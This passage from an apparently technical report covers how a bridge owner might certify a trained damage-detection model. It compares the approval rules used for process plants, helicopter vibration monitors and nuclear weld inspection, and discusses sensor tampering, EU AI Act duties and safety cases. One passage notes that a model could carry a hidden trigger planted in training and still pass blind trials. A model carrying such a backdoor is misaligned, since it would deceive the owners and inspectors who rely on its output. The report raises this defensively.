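Independent protection therefore has to differ from the monitoring system in what it measures, how it decides and how its alarm reaches a person. On the bridge, the displacement gauge should have its own logger and modem, with different passwords and preferably a different installer. Its alarm should go straight to the duty engineer. If it first appears on the monitoring supplier's dashboard, an intruder in the supplier's systems can suppress both the gauge's alarm and the monitoring system's.

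An inspection is the most independent check, as long as the crew records its findings before seeing the model's output. An owner who can't afford a full inspection every two years might still pay for a short one that covers only the kinds of damage the model misses.

### When attackers falsify the safety switch's readings

Engineers who don't trust a complicated controller sometimes pair it with a simple, proven fallback and a monitor that switches between them. This arrangement, called runtime assurance, is meant to avoid the need to trust the learned controller, but the switch relies on measurements that an attacker can also falsify.

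Al-Eryani proves when an owner can still rely on such a switch if an attacker can corrupt any q measurement channels. Without noise, a switch that activates only when the system has actually left its permitted range can guarantee safety if and only if the safety-relevant quantity can still be determined from the remaining channels after any 2q are removed.

The factor of two is easiest to understand with gauges that all measure the same movement. If two of four gauges read 10 mm and the other two read 30 mm, an attacker who controls two of them could have produced either pair of readings, and neither pair is a majority. With five gauges, the three that the attacker doesn't control agree and form a majority, and removing any four still leaves one to read. Al-Eryani's condition extends this reasoning to sensors that measure different but related things.

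He applied it to a simulated mobile network with six cells, where phones supply some measurements and counters inside the base stations supply others. With three counters, the switch could tolerate two corrupted channels if the attacker could reach any channel. If the attacker could corrupt only the phone measurements, the switch could tolerate all six being false, because the three counters were enough to determine the network's state. Two counters were not enough, and the number of corrupted channels the switch could tolerate stayed at one.

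Below the threshold, the owner can still keep the system safe by accepting interruptions. The switch can act on the worst explanation that fits the readings, which for the four gauges means assuming 30 mm. In one simulation with a safety limit of 1.0, a switch that acted on a harmless explanation chosen by the attacker never intervened, and the true value reached 52.9. A switch that acted on the worst explanation kept the true value to 0.58. However, the attacker can still force an interruption at will.

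The theorem covers simplified linear systems, and the tests used small simulations. The theorem assumes that the attacker keeps corrupting the same channels, and its guarantee weakens when measurements are noisy. The calculation also needs an accurate model of the system. When Al-Eryani fitted one to simulated data with an error of only 0.14%, the number of corrupted channels that seemed tolerable wrongly rose from one to three. He corrected this by excluding evidence too faint to use in practice.

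The distinction between trusted and untrusted channels matters for the bridge because whoever controls the logger controls the readings from all 12 accelerometers, so no analysis of those readings can restore the guarantee. If separate gauges could detect every dangerous condition by themselves, the owner could safely ignore the accelerometers when deciding whether to close the road, and the model would still be useful for early warning. But no affordable set of gauges detects every dangerous crack, so the owner still needs inspections.

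### A fallback the owner can carry out

The owner should decide in advance which events make the readings untrustworthy, such as a failed signature, a gap in the numbering, a disagreement between neighbouring sensors or an alarm from the separate gauge. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train manufacturer Alstom, suggests including cases where the certificate's radius is too small. The system would then hand over to a fallback, a slower method of analysis or a person.

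On the bridge, any of these events should make the output "no result", and enough of these in a row should cancel the permission to skip a visit. An attacker could then force an inspection by jamming a sensor. The owner would lose a day's work, and the crew might arrive while the attacker's equipment is still there. If the system can close the road automatically, "no result" should trigger a milder response, perhaps a weight limit until an engineer arrives, because otherwise a cut cable would close the road.

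A fallback also needs enough capacity. In one of Al-Eryani's simulations, the switch received true readings and acted correctly, but the network still became overloaded because the fallback couldn't handle the extra traffic. Inspection crews can have the same problem. Suppose the authority with 40 bridges, whose crew can visit 20 a year, uses the model to extend its inspection interval from two years to four. It now needs only ten visits a year, so it halves the crew. If the supplier then sends a bad update to every bridge, the authority can't trust any of the readings, but the smaller crew still needs four years to visit all the bridges. To be able to return to two-year visits, the authority would have to keep the larger crew or have a contract with another one that could start quickly, and either would reduce the savings from monitoring.

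## How other safety-critical engineering approves its equipment

The bridge owner has to decide how far to trust the monitor before it has been tested by real damage. Engineers in other industries have dealt with this problem for decades. A chemical plant's emergency shutdown system is rarely needed but must work when it is, and much the same is true of the vibration monitor on a helicopter gearbox and the ultrasonic inspection of a reactor weld. To assess such equipment, process engineers rely mainly on failure rates, while helicopter makers rely mainly on tests of damaged parts. Nuclear inspectors use written arguments backed by trials on hidden flaws.

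### Process plants: failure rates and a separate safety system

The process industry follows two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61508 covers electronic and programmable safety equipment in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it to plants that handle chemicals, oil or gas. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues (2026) still cite the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. The second edition of IEC 61511 dates from 2016.

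Engineers start with the hazard, such as a tank overflowing. They estimate how often it would happen without protection, decide how often they can tolerate it, and use the ratio to set a safety integrity level (SIL) for the function that shuts the inlet valve. If the tank would overflow once in 10 years and the owner accepts once in 1,000 years, the function may fail no more than once in 100 demands.

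The designer then has to show that the equipment meets this limit. Hidden faults matter most, because a valve that has rusted open looks the same as one that works. Suppose such faults arise at a steady rate λ, and a technician tests the valve every T years and repairs any fault. The chance that the valve has failed is zero just after a test and about λT just before the next one, so on average

probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

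If a valve of this type sticks once a century on average and the technician tests it every two years, the average probability that it is stuck when needed is 0.01 × 2 / 2 = 0.01, which just meets the target. With four years between tests, the probability would be 0.02, which misses it. The industry calls these checks proof tests, and a plant that skips one no longer has the protection it claimed.

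A program with a bug fails every time the same conditions arise, however new the computer is. IEC 61508 calls failures caused by design errors "systematic" and assigns them no rate. Instead, it lists development and testing techniques, with more demanding ones at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). The 2010 edition recommends against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above.

IEC 61511 also expects the safety system to be separate enough from the plant's ordinary controls that a fault in the controls can't disable it. The ordinary controls can still count as protection, but unless engineers build them to the safety standard, an owner may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from them, however good their record.

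Somebody other than the designer has to check all this. Under IEC 61508, an independent person may be enough at SIL 1, while SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. IEC 61511 requires an assessment before the hazard is present, which usually means before the dangerous material enters the plant. Anyone changing the safety system later must first analyse the effect on safety, then repeat the checks the change affects.

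Since 2016, IEC 61511 has also required a security risk assessment of the safety system. For the details, plants turn to another family of standards, IEC 62443, which divides a site into zones and the connections between them and gives each a target security level. The levels describe the attacker that the zone should withstand:

| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who causes harm by accident or casual misuse |
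| 2 | Someone acting deliberately, with simple means and general skills |
| 3 | Someone with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial control |
| 4 | As level 3, but with extensive resources and strong motivation |

This scale does not include frequency. In the bridge's threat model, the outsider who tries default passwords belongs at level 2 and the state-backed group at level 4.

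Separation alone doesn't keep an attacker out. In 2017, attackers installed malware, later named Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers were meant to protect the plant if everything else failed. Engineers discovered the intrusion because the controllers detected an internal mismatch and shut the plant down. The controllers had been left in a mode that allowed remote reprogramming, which a physical key switch could have prevented.

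### Helicopters: credit for a vibration monitor

A cracked gear or bearing in a helicopter's main gearbox can bring the aircraft down. Health and usage monitoring systems (HUMS) record vibrations from the gearbox and rotors, reduce them to a few indicators and raise an alert when an indicator looks abnormal. This is the closest parallel to the bridge, and here too the operator would like to inspect less often.

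In the United States, the guidance is a section of AC 29-2C, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular. Its central term is "credit", which *PHM Standards Panel 2012* (Walz, 2012) defines as approval for a monitoring application that adds to, replaces or intervenes in accepted maintenance or flight practice. *HUMS* (Lougee, 2002) discusses elements of the guidance, including an assessment of how critical the whole chain is and validation of the algorithms and rejection limits behind the credit. An applicant can lower the criticality by adding other safeguards.

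The FAA's *AC 43-218*, as updated in December 2025, extends the idea to other aircraft. It distinguishes general credit from an "airworthiness determination", in which the FAA lets the monitoring system be the sole source for judging that a monitored system is safe to operate. A bridge owner who cancels a visit because the model has raised no alarm is making the equivalent of an airworthiness determination.

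The FAA's list, *Advisory Circulars (ACs)*, shows AC 29-2C as still active, with nine changes incorporated. But in *CS-29 Amendment 12* (2024), EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, withdrew recognition of the FAA section for certifying vibration monitors and replaced it with a more detailed procedure.

EASA classifies vibration monitors by how people use their output. A monitor that only supplies extra information needs the least evidence, but its documents must state that it brings no safety benefit and may not replace any maintenance task, even partly. A commenter on the draft told EASA that this "promotes a falsity", since extra data can help a mechanic find a fault early. The objection is reasonable, but EASA kept the wording, which at least stops an operator from dropping an inspection because the monitor has shown no fault for a year.

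Monitors that operators must carry for riskier work, such as offshore flights, need somewhat more. Credit applications, such as EASA's example of extending an inspection interval from 10 flight hours to 100, need the most.

The limit on how often such a monitor may fail depends on what happens if it misses the fault. For a catastrophic failure with no other safeguard, the limit is one monitor failure in a billion flight hours. EASA relaxes the limit if a separate inspection or monitor would give one chance to catch the fault in time, and relaxes it again for two or more chances. For a hazardous failure, one grade below catastrophic, the limit is one in 100,000 flight hours with one such chance and one in 10,000 with two or more.

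The same reasoning makes it harder for the bridge owner to justify inspecting less often. Suppose a crack takes three years to grow from a size that inspectors reliably find to one that endangers the bridge. Visits every two years guarantee at least one inspection in that time, but visits every four years do not, because the crack could become detectable just after one visit and dangerous a year before the next. If the owner moved to four years, the inspections would no longer justify a looser limit for the monitor, so it would have to meet a stricter one just as the owner began to rely on it more.

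The manufacturer also has to show that the monitor detects real damage. EASA expects direct evidence, such as tests in which engineers let a fault develop naturally or run a part with a planted defect. For a catastrophic failure, it suggests seven independent tests in the most demanding class, falling to four where the vibrations are easy to interpret and the monitor exceeds the minimum performance. The tests should cover the case where damage is hardest to detect. The time from clearly detectable damage to failure must also be at least three times the longest interval between data reviews.

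Seven tests sound like very few. By the calculation used earlier for safety integrity levels, seven detections without a miss only rule out a miss rate above about 35%:

1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35

EASA requires the tests to show that the maker understands how the fault grows and why it changes the vibration. The tests alone can't establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours, so EASA relies on conservative test conditions, safety factors and repeated chances of detection for the rest of the margin.

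The assumptions are then checked against service experience. EASA recommends that a new application collect data from at least eight helicopters and two operators, over at least two years and 5,000 flight hours. The operator can normally use the credit from the start of this period, provided the evidence at approval was strong enough. If it wasn't, EASA can grant only part of the credit, or none, until the data have been collected. The bridge owner could similarly extend the interval to three years before going to four.

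EASA considers it very difficult to show that a vibration monitor is reliable enough for a pilot to be instructed to land immediately on its warning, and prefers milder instructions such as reducing power. Automatically imposing a weight limit on a bridge, rather than automatically closing it, follows the same logic.

This guidance gives much less attention to deliberate attacks. It mentions cybersecurity in connection with sending data to the ground during flight. To protect data files between the aircraft and the ground computer, EASA suggests a cyclic redundancy check, a short number calculated from the file that reveals accidental corruption. An attacker who alters the file can calculate a new number, so the check doesn't protect against tampering. Other European rules cover electronic attacks on the aircraft's own systems, but the analysis often runs on ordinary computers on the ground,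 where the specifications for large helicopters don't directly apply.

For those computers, EASA asks the manufacturer to supply a procedure that operators can run to confirm that the software behaves correctly, including after a change to the operating system or software version. If the monitor stops working, the operator may have to go back to the maintenance schedule that applied without it.

These rules leave a lot to judgement. SAE International's *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* gives applicants a process and a checklist, but leaves the applicant and the regulator to decide how much mitigation and evidence is enough. *Regulatory Aspects For Health Management In Aviation*, a comparison by the German aerospace centre DLR, finds that each existing guideline covers only part of the chain from sensor to maintenance decision, which creates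 blind spots during development.

### Nuclear inspection: written argument and hidden flaws

Inspectors use ultrasound and other non-destructive methods to look for cracks in reactor vessels and pipes. An inspection can wrongly report a cracked weld as sound, just as a damage detector can miss damage. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), which plant operators lead, publishes a method for showing beforehand that an inspection will find the defects it has to find. The fifth issue of this method, *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing*, appeared in April 2026.

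A qualification begins with the plant operator describing the component, the types, sizes and positions of the defects that matter, and the detection performance required. ENIQ distinguishes defects that inspectors have already found in such a component from defects that engineers expect from experience elsewhere. It holds that qualification is impossible if nobody can specify the defects at all. By this standard, a supplier could try to qualify a bridge monitor to detect a pier that has settled by 80 millimetres, but could not qualify one to "detect damage".

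One of the two parts of the evidence is the technical justification, a written case that draws on physical reasoning, computer models, laboratory work and field experience. ENIQ wants it because a statistical demonstration often needs more defects than anyone can make. Nobody can draw a detection curve for a bridge for the same reason. The justification must explain why an inspection that found the flaws in the test pieces would also have found the other possible flaws.

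It also has to identify the essential parameters, meaning the conditions that significantly affect the result, and the range in which each may vary. The qualification is valid only within those ranges. On a bridge, the essential parameters would include the temperature, the traffic and the number of working sensors. A certificate that covered 0 to 30 °C would leave the owner without a valid result below freezing.

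The other part is practical trials on test pieces with deliberate flaws, normally including those that experts consider hardest to find. In an open trial, the inspection team knows about the flaws and has to explain its results in full, while in a blind trial it doesn't know about them. ENIQ recommends open trials for the equipment and procedure and keeps personnel qualification separate, so that a failure can be traced to the right cause.

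In a blind trial, the qualification body conceals the identifying marks on the test pieces, locks away the drawings and watches the candidates continuously. No data may leave the site, and ENIQ warns about equipment with an electronic memory. Test pieces that candidates have practised on can't be used in a blind trial.

An independent panel, called the qualification body, judges the evidence. It can be an outside organisation, a permanent and independent part of the operator's company, or a group that meets for one job. The amount of evidence it requires can vary with the component's importance to safety and the difficulty of the inspection. ENIQ's *Qualification Levels and Approaches* (2025) gives guidance on this. The operator remains responsible for the inspection, and where the law requires approval, the certificate only supports the regulator's decision.

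The outcome also differs from a SIL. *A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology* (Gandossi and Simola, 2007) describes it as generally a statement on whether there is high confidence that the inspection will perform as required. A bridge owner would have to convert that statement into a probability before using it in a risk calculation, which would require further assumptions.

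A certificate for equipment and procedures can last indefinitely, but any technical change has to go back to the qualification body. Purely editorial changes don't. If results from the field contradict the qualification, the body has to analyse them and update its file.

The secrecy protects against candidates who cheat, and cheating is also the most likely form of dishonesty from a supplier of bridge monitors. It does not protect against someone who falsifies readings during a real inspection. Nuclear plants have separate security rules and guarded fences, whereas a cabinet under a road bridge usually has only a padlock.

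### How the rules are adapting to trained models

Trained models are a problem under ENIQ's methodology, where an inspection is unsuitable for qualification if its procedure doesn't set out the decision steps in full. An inspection that depends on an experienced analyst recognizing a crack without being able to explain how fails that requirement, and on a strict reading, so does one that depends on a neural network.

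Under ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), whose first issue the 2026 methodology still cites, the developer finishes training and freezes the model, and the qualification body then treats it like any other software with a version number. Because nobody can justify every parameter by physical reasoning, the supplier has to provide more experimental evidence.

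Open and blind trials merge into a single blind trial, using data that the qualification body designs, controls and reserves for this trial. A bridge owner needs the same kind of protected reference set and an organisation to look after it. The trial can include flaws smaller than those the model has to find, to show how much margin it has. Flaw types that were rare in the training data may also count as worst cases, even if a person would find them easily.

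The guidance does not cover models that continue to learn in service, but ENIQ sketches a way to handle them. The approved model stays in use while a second copy learns from the new data, and nobody uses the copy's results until it is also qualified. A bridge supplier could do the same fairly easily.

ENIQ concludes that a model needs qualification however people use it, because even a model that checks a human analyst's work afterwards could influence the analyst, despite the intention to keep the two independent. EASA accepts uncredited monitors with far less evidence. The difference may come from the kind of work, since an analyst reading ultrasonic data has to make the same judgement as the model, whereas a mechanic opening a gearbox can see the gear. A bridge crew that has read the model's report before a visit is somewhere between these two cases.

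The guidance also recommends monitoring the rate of false calls. Uncracked metal is far more common than cracked metal, so if the incoming data drift away from the training data, false calls will probably rise before anyone notices a missed crack. Monitoring false calls would also give early warning on a bridge whose sensors are ageing. It wouldn't detect an attacker who replays old files, because those files cause no more false calls than they did the first time.

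ENIQ's guidance doesn't address deliberate attacks on the model. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE*, which covers similar inspections in shipping and other industries, lists cybersecurity among the considerations and leaves responsibility for the outcome with qualified people. For nuclear plants, *Machine learning for NDT in the Finnish nuclear industry* reports meetings with qualification bodies, which considered the ENIQ framework flexible enough for machine learning. Their view seems right for accidental errors.

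Functional safety, the field that IEC 61508 covers, is harder to apply to machine learning. Engineers trace each software requirement to particular lines of code, then measure how much of the code their tests run. A small neural network performs the same multiplications and additions on every input, so testing it on a single reading runs nearly every line. The tester would have nearly complete coverage but still know almost nothing about whether the model detects cracks.

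*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a joint technical report by two international standards bodies, addresses this mismatch. According to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, it states that code coverage doesn't apply to such models and that developers should rely on system design, robust training and monitoring during operation. The report covers AI inside a safety function, AI that helps engineers develop one, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. A bridge with a fixed displacement alarm alongside the trained model resembles the third case.

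ISO/IEC's report was still current in August 2026, but it describes methods and doesn't set requirements. A successor in several parts, TS 22440, is meant to set them. ISO/IEC registered the part on requirements as a project in May 2024 and closed voting and comments on a committee draft of the examples in April 2026. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series will include general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. A committee draft can still change, so a supplier that claims to follow TS 22440 should state which version it used.

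Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that railways currently use AI only where safety doesn't depend on it. They note that models are typically 80% to 99% accurate, well short of what SILs require. For a function that works continuously, SIL 1 allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. A model that judges one reading an hour with 99% accuracy makes an error about every 100 hours, a thousand times that rate.

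The comparison is a little unfair, since a single wrong reading is seldom a dangerous failure. Most errors in monitoring a bridge would be false alarms, and a model that misses a crack at noon may detect it at one o'clock. But the gap is so large that a supplier would need strong evidence that the errors don't persist.

They also recommend defining an operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. For a model that examines photographs of welds, engineers limited the image's brightness, its rotation (to 30 degrees either way) and its shift in position (to 5 millimetres). These limits closely resemble ENIQ's essential parameters. A trained model has the advantage that software can check every reading against the limits and withhold the result when one falls outside them.

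EASA has gone further than the rail industry towards rules for trained models. In March 2024 it issued the second version of a concept paper on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. In it, EASA asks developers to define the operating conditions, control the quality of the training data, verify the model on separate data and identify security risks that come from using machine learning. In November 2025 EASA published a first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI for comment. Neither document binds manufacturers, but both show what EASA is likely to ask for.

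### Bridges beside the other fields

China has had a national code for monitoring buildings and bridges, GB 50982, since 2014, and the British construction research body CIRIA published a guide to structural health monitoring (SHM) in 2020. Such documents mainly cover how to choose and install sensors and manage the data. They give much less guidance on proving that a trained model will detect damage, and no widely accepted body certifies such models for bridges.

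| Field | Shown before use | Who checks | Deliberate attack | After a change | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process plants | Failure rate within a limit, separation from ordinary controls | Independent assessor | Security risk assessment, levels by type of attacker | Safety analysis, then repeat affected checks | TR 5469 describes methods, successor in draft |
| Helicopters | Direct tests of damaged parts, margin in time, other safeguards | Aviation regulator | Rules for aircraft systems, little on monitoring itself | Checks on new software, separate approval for more credit | Concept paper and proposed rules |
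| Nuclear inspection | Written justification, trials on deliberate flaws | Qualification body, then regulator if the law requires it | Secrecy against cheating in trials | Technical changes go back to the body | Guidance since 2021: frozen model, one blind trial |
| Bridge monitoring | Suitable sensors and data handling, no common test for missed damage | Usually the owner or its consultant | General guidance for industrial systems | Whatever the contract specifies | No widely adopted requirement |

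A bridge owner can't fill the last row just by choosing one of the others, because each depends on something that a bridge may not have, such as a known failure rate or a supply of damaged parts.

### What a bridge owner can borrow

The process industry's formula, λT/2, assumes that equipment fails independently of the demands on it. For example, a valve is no more likely to stick when the tank is about to overflow. But a contractor who hides a failing repair falsifies the readings because the repair is failing, so the monitor is most likely to be wrong when the owner needs it. No failure rate λ can represent this dependence, so an owner who enters "one attack in 50 years" into the formula gets a meaningless answer.

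The formula is still useful for loose cables and dead sensors. For attackers, the owner can use the security levels in IEC 62443 and write into the contract that the logger and its connections must withstand, for example, a level 2 attacker. The level doesn't measure how likely an attack is, but it is a definite requirement that the supplier can build to and a tester can check. However, the standard was written for control systems, and meeting it doesn't show that the model can withstand adversarial examples.

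The tenfold cap on ordinary controls would also work well here as a rule of thumb. Until a monitor has passed a full examination, the owner could assume that it misses at least one case of serious damage in ten, whatever the supplier's test results. The figure has no special basis for bridges, but using it would prevent an excellent score on an easy test from justifying a long gap between inspections.

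Proof tests can also be adapted. The owner can't damage the deck every year to test the alarm, but can park loaded lorries on it. Spreading 40 tonnes of lorries along a 400-tonne deck adds 10% to its mass and should lower its natural frequencies by roughly 5%. The lorries' suspension makes the real effect harder to predict, so an engineer would have to measure it once when the system is new. If a later test gives a very different result, something between the accelerometers and the owner's screen has changed.

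An unannounced test of this kind would also expose a replay of old readings, since last spring's files contain no parked lorries. Somebody who knew the date could switch the genuine readings back on for the afternoon, so the owner shouldn't tell the monitoring staff when the lorries are coming. The test wouldn't show that the model can detect a crack, which changes the vibrations differently from a parked lorry.

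A trained model has no line-by-line specification, but ENIQ's combination of a frozen model, a defined range of conditions and a blind trial works without one. It treats the model much as regulators have long treated expert inspectors, whose judgement nobody can write down completely either. Its weak point is deliberate tampering. Inspectors are usually assumed to have no hidden trigger, but a model could have one planted during training and still pass every blind trial. The owner therefore needs the supplier's training records as well as the trial.

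The biggest problem is that large structures are unique. Helicopters of one type have nearly identical gearboxes, and mechanics open them at overhaul and find out whether the monitor was right, so eight helicopters can provide useful evidence about a ninth. Bridges of one basic type are less alike, as Pivetta and colleagues found when they tried to predict a healthy bridge's frequency from those of other bridges.

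A trial period on the owner's bridge can't do everything a controlled introduction does for a helicopter. Two years of monitoring alongside normal inspections would show how often the model raises false alarms, how well it works through two winters and whether its sensors last. But if the bridge stays sound, the trial would provide no evidence about whether the model misses damage.

Bridge engineers would most like to copy the practice of planting defects in test parts. Their nearest equivalent to a test part is a bridge due for demolition, like the Z24 in Switzerland. If several authorities agreed to instrument such bridges and damage them in stages, an independent body could keep some of the recordings secret for blind trials. EASA's seven tests suggest that a modest number of bridges might be worthwhile, whereas a purely statistical approach would take 435 damaged bridges. Seven bridges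 would support a weaker conclusion than seven gearboxes, because bridges differ much more from one another. The supplier would have to justify in writing why the results apply to the owner's bridge, and an unconvinced examiner could refuse the certificate.

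## Deciding on adoption and keeping the approval valid

No widely accepted body certifies damage detectors for bridges, so the owner has to make the decision and be able to defend it. The owner should first check whether the law allows the plan. In the United States, for example, federal rules normally require a routine inspection of a highway bridge every 24 months, and allow longer gaps only for bridges that meet set conditions. An owner whose bridge doesn't meet them can't skip an inspection, however well the model did in its tests.

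### What the EU's AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Under point 2 of Annex III, these include safety components used in managing and operating road traffic and in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of critical infrastructure, or people's health and safety.

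The high-risk duties for Annex III systems don't apply until 2 December 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new date doesn't depend on when technical standards appear, so companies shouldn't plan on another extension. A system already in service by 2 December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly. But public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Since public authorities own most road bridges, buying early would usually only delay the owner's duties by two years and eight months.

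Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The supplier must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The system should withstand faults as far as possible, for example through backups. Its security measures should address poisoned data, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial examples where appropriate. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* reports that the Omnibus left these core requirements unchanged.

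The article sets no figures, and a supplier could truthfully state a high accuracy for a model that detects no damage. The Act doesn't provide for independent review either, because suppliers of critical-infrastructure systems under Annex III assess their own products.

### Whether a bridge monitor is high-risk

Whether the system is high-risk depends partly on who owns the bridge. According to McCann FitzGerald's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system is high-risk under point 2 only if it is a safety component, its use concerns one of the listed services, and the government has designated the organisation using it a "critical entity" under a separate directive. The same model could therefore be high-risk for a national road agency but not for a small town.

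Whether a system is high-risk also depends on how the owner uses the model. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples from the draft, classifies a system that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges as high-risk because its failure could leave people on a bridge that is about to collapse. Predictive maintenance is not high-risk if it is one of several precautions and the infrastructure can operate safely without it.

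A damage detector on a bridge that a crew still visits every two years resembles the maintenance example. If the owner starts skipping visits because the model raises no alarms, the model is no longer just an extra precaution, and most of the reason for exempting it disappears. The draft also lists as a safety function the detection of maintenance needs that could directly compromise a structure if ignored. So for a critical entity, the four-year plan would probably make the monitor high-risk, though the final guidelines could change this.

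The European Commission's examples aren't fully consistent. The Commission describes the heavy-object system as an addition that isn't needed to manage the bridge, yet still counts it as high-risk. Anomaly detection on electricity-grid data is high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdown, but exempt when it only adds to what a human operator considers. Systems used solely for cybersecurity are also exempt, so the category of a water plant's process anomaly detector might depend on whether the plant bought it to find attacks or dangerous pressures.

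Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's obligations. An owner who buys a "maintenance aid" and then cancels inspections because of it might take on those obligations. The purchase contract should therefore state what people will do differently because of the model.

### Voluntary guidance

The closest US and allied guidance, from CISA and its partners, is voluntary. It advises owners to ask first whether an established method would meet the need. If they still choose AI, it advises testing it on equipment built for testing, then on realistic equipment that isn't in service, and only then on the working plant. It also advises owners to set thresholds for going back to a system without AI.

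Some of the advice could be written directly into a bridge contract. The supplier should disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and the owner should control when to switch AI features off. The owner should also ask whether the system can run on site without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud, since that would give outsiders fewer ways to get into the system.

The guidance is weaker on missed detections. In its invented business case, a model predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in equipment effectiveness. The only risk listed is that workers could replace equipment too early. The case sets no limit on missed failures, so a bridge owner who copied it would have no limit on missed cracks. It requires only that false alarms be "rare".

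The US standards institute NIST is planning a profile, or guide, for applying its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to critical infrastructure. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) give the example of a plant-monitoring model that developers have hardened against adversarial input and that somebody watches for conditions outside its verified range. This is close to what Champneys and colleagues asked for in 2020. But the note sets out aims and contains no tests, and NIST's programme page still mentioned no finished profile at the end of September 2026.

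### The safety case

Neither the law nor the guidance specifies how good a bridge monitor has to be, so the owner needs a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a claim that could turn out to be false. For the bridge, the claim might be that a dangerous crack is no more likely to go unnoticed with the model running and a visit every four years than with a visit every two years.

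That claim is too broad to test directly, so the owner divides it into smaller ones.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model detects cracks before they are dangerous | Tests on recordings from other structures | This bridge may respond differently |
| Nobody can feed it false readings unnoticed | Attack test, key register | One contractor still has a cabin key |
| It works in all the weather the bridge gets | Trial over two winters | Neither winter had a long frost |
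| Somebody acts on an alarm | Unannounced test alarms | Staff change |
| The crew can go back to two-year visits | Standby contract | The same firm serves 40 bridges |

The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, such as the reasons a result from another bridge should hold for this one. It is easy to leave out because a thick folder of test reports looks convincing without it.

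The owner can resolve a doubt by collecting more evidence or by narrowing the claim. If neither works, a named person has to accept the doubt or reject the use. Narrowing the claim often takes the least work. For example, an owner with no evidence of how the model performs in a long frost can exclude frost from the claim and treat the model's output as "no result" below a set temperature.

Doubts add up faster than people tend to expect. Suppose an engineer is 90% confident in each of the five smaller claims, and the main claim needs all five. If the claims are independent, the chance that all are true is

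0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Without independence, it could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. These figures are judgements, not measurements, so the result is mainly useful as a warning that five fairly good answers do not together justify high confidence.

People can also use a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the fire hazard. A bridge owner could make the same mistake after five years without an alarm. One remedy is to pay the reviewer to look for reasons the claim is false, and to publish or at least keep the findings.

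### Five criteria and how to measure them

Thapa and colleagues offer a checklist for this review, with five criteria for judging whether a security technique is likely to remain useful in operation. They derived the criteria from 226 sources on AI in critical infrastructure. They wrote the criteria for general-purpose AI and say the list isn't a complete compliance framework. It contains no pass marks, so an owner has to turn each criterion into a measurement.

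| Criterion | Possible measurement on the bridge | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection-to-containment latency | Time from a test alarm to a weight limit | When a real crack became detectable |
| Explainability and interpretability | Engineers' decisions on past alarms, with and without the explanation | Behaviour at night or under pressure |
| Adversarial robustness | Lowest recall that a tester achieves | Attacks that nobody tried |
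| Supply-chain risk mitigation | Share of data and software with a verified origin, time to restore the old version | Whether the model detects damage |
| Incident response | Results of an exercise with a simulated bad update | An incident that affects many owners at once |

Incident response and the alarm part of latency are the easiest to measure, since a stopwatch and a few exercises are enough. Robustness is the hardest, because Thapa and colleagues want evidence of safety when attacks and operating problems combine, and even six kinds of attack make 15 possible pairs. An owner can test a few likely combinations, such as a replay of old files during a frost, but the result will only show the worst case found. Thapa and colleagues also accept that, in the supply chain, a verified origin doesn't prove safe behaviour.

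Latency is more informative than an accuracy score because it includes the people who have to respond. It can mislead, though, if the owner looks only at the average. Suppose it takes 10 days from a crack becoming detectable to a weight limit when the model raises an alarm, and the model never detects one crack in ten. Inspectors find the missed cracks at the next visit, after an average wait of half the inspection interval. With recall r, the average is

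average delay = r × 10 days + (1 − r) × half the interval

| Arrangement | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Visits every two years, no model | 365 days | 2 years |
| Visits every two years, with the model | 46 days | 2 years |
| Visits every four years, with the model | 82 days | 4 years |

The owner's plan cuts the average delay from a year to under three months but doubles the longest delay. If a crack takes three years to grow from detectable to dangerous, as assumed earlier, one in four cracks would become dangerous between four-yearly visits. The model would miss a tenth of those, so 2.5% of all cracks would become dangerous unnoticed, compared with none on the present timetable. If someone suppressed the alarms, the share would rise to 25%.

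### Limits before results

The owner should write down the acceptance limits before anyone runs a test, because a supplier with enough attempts can pass almost any test. Suppose a poor model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the supplier tries ten different versions or thresholds, and each has an independent chance, the probability that at least one passes is

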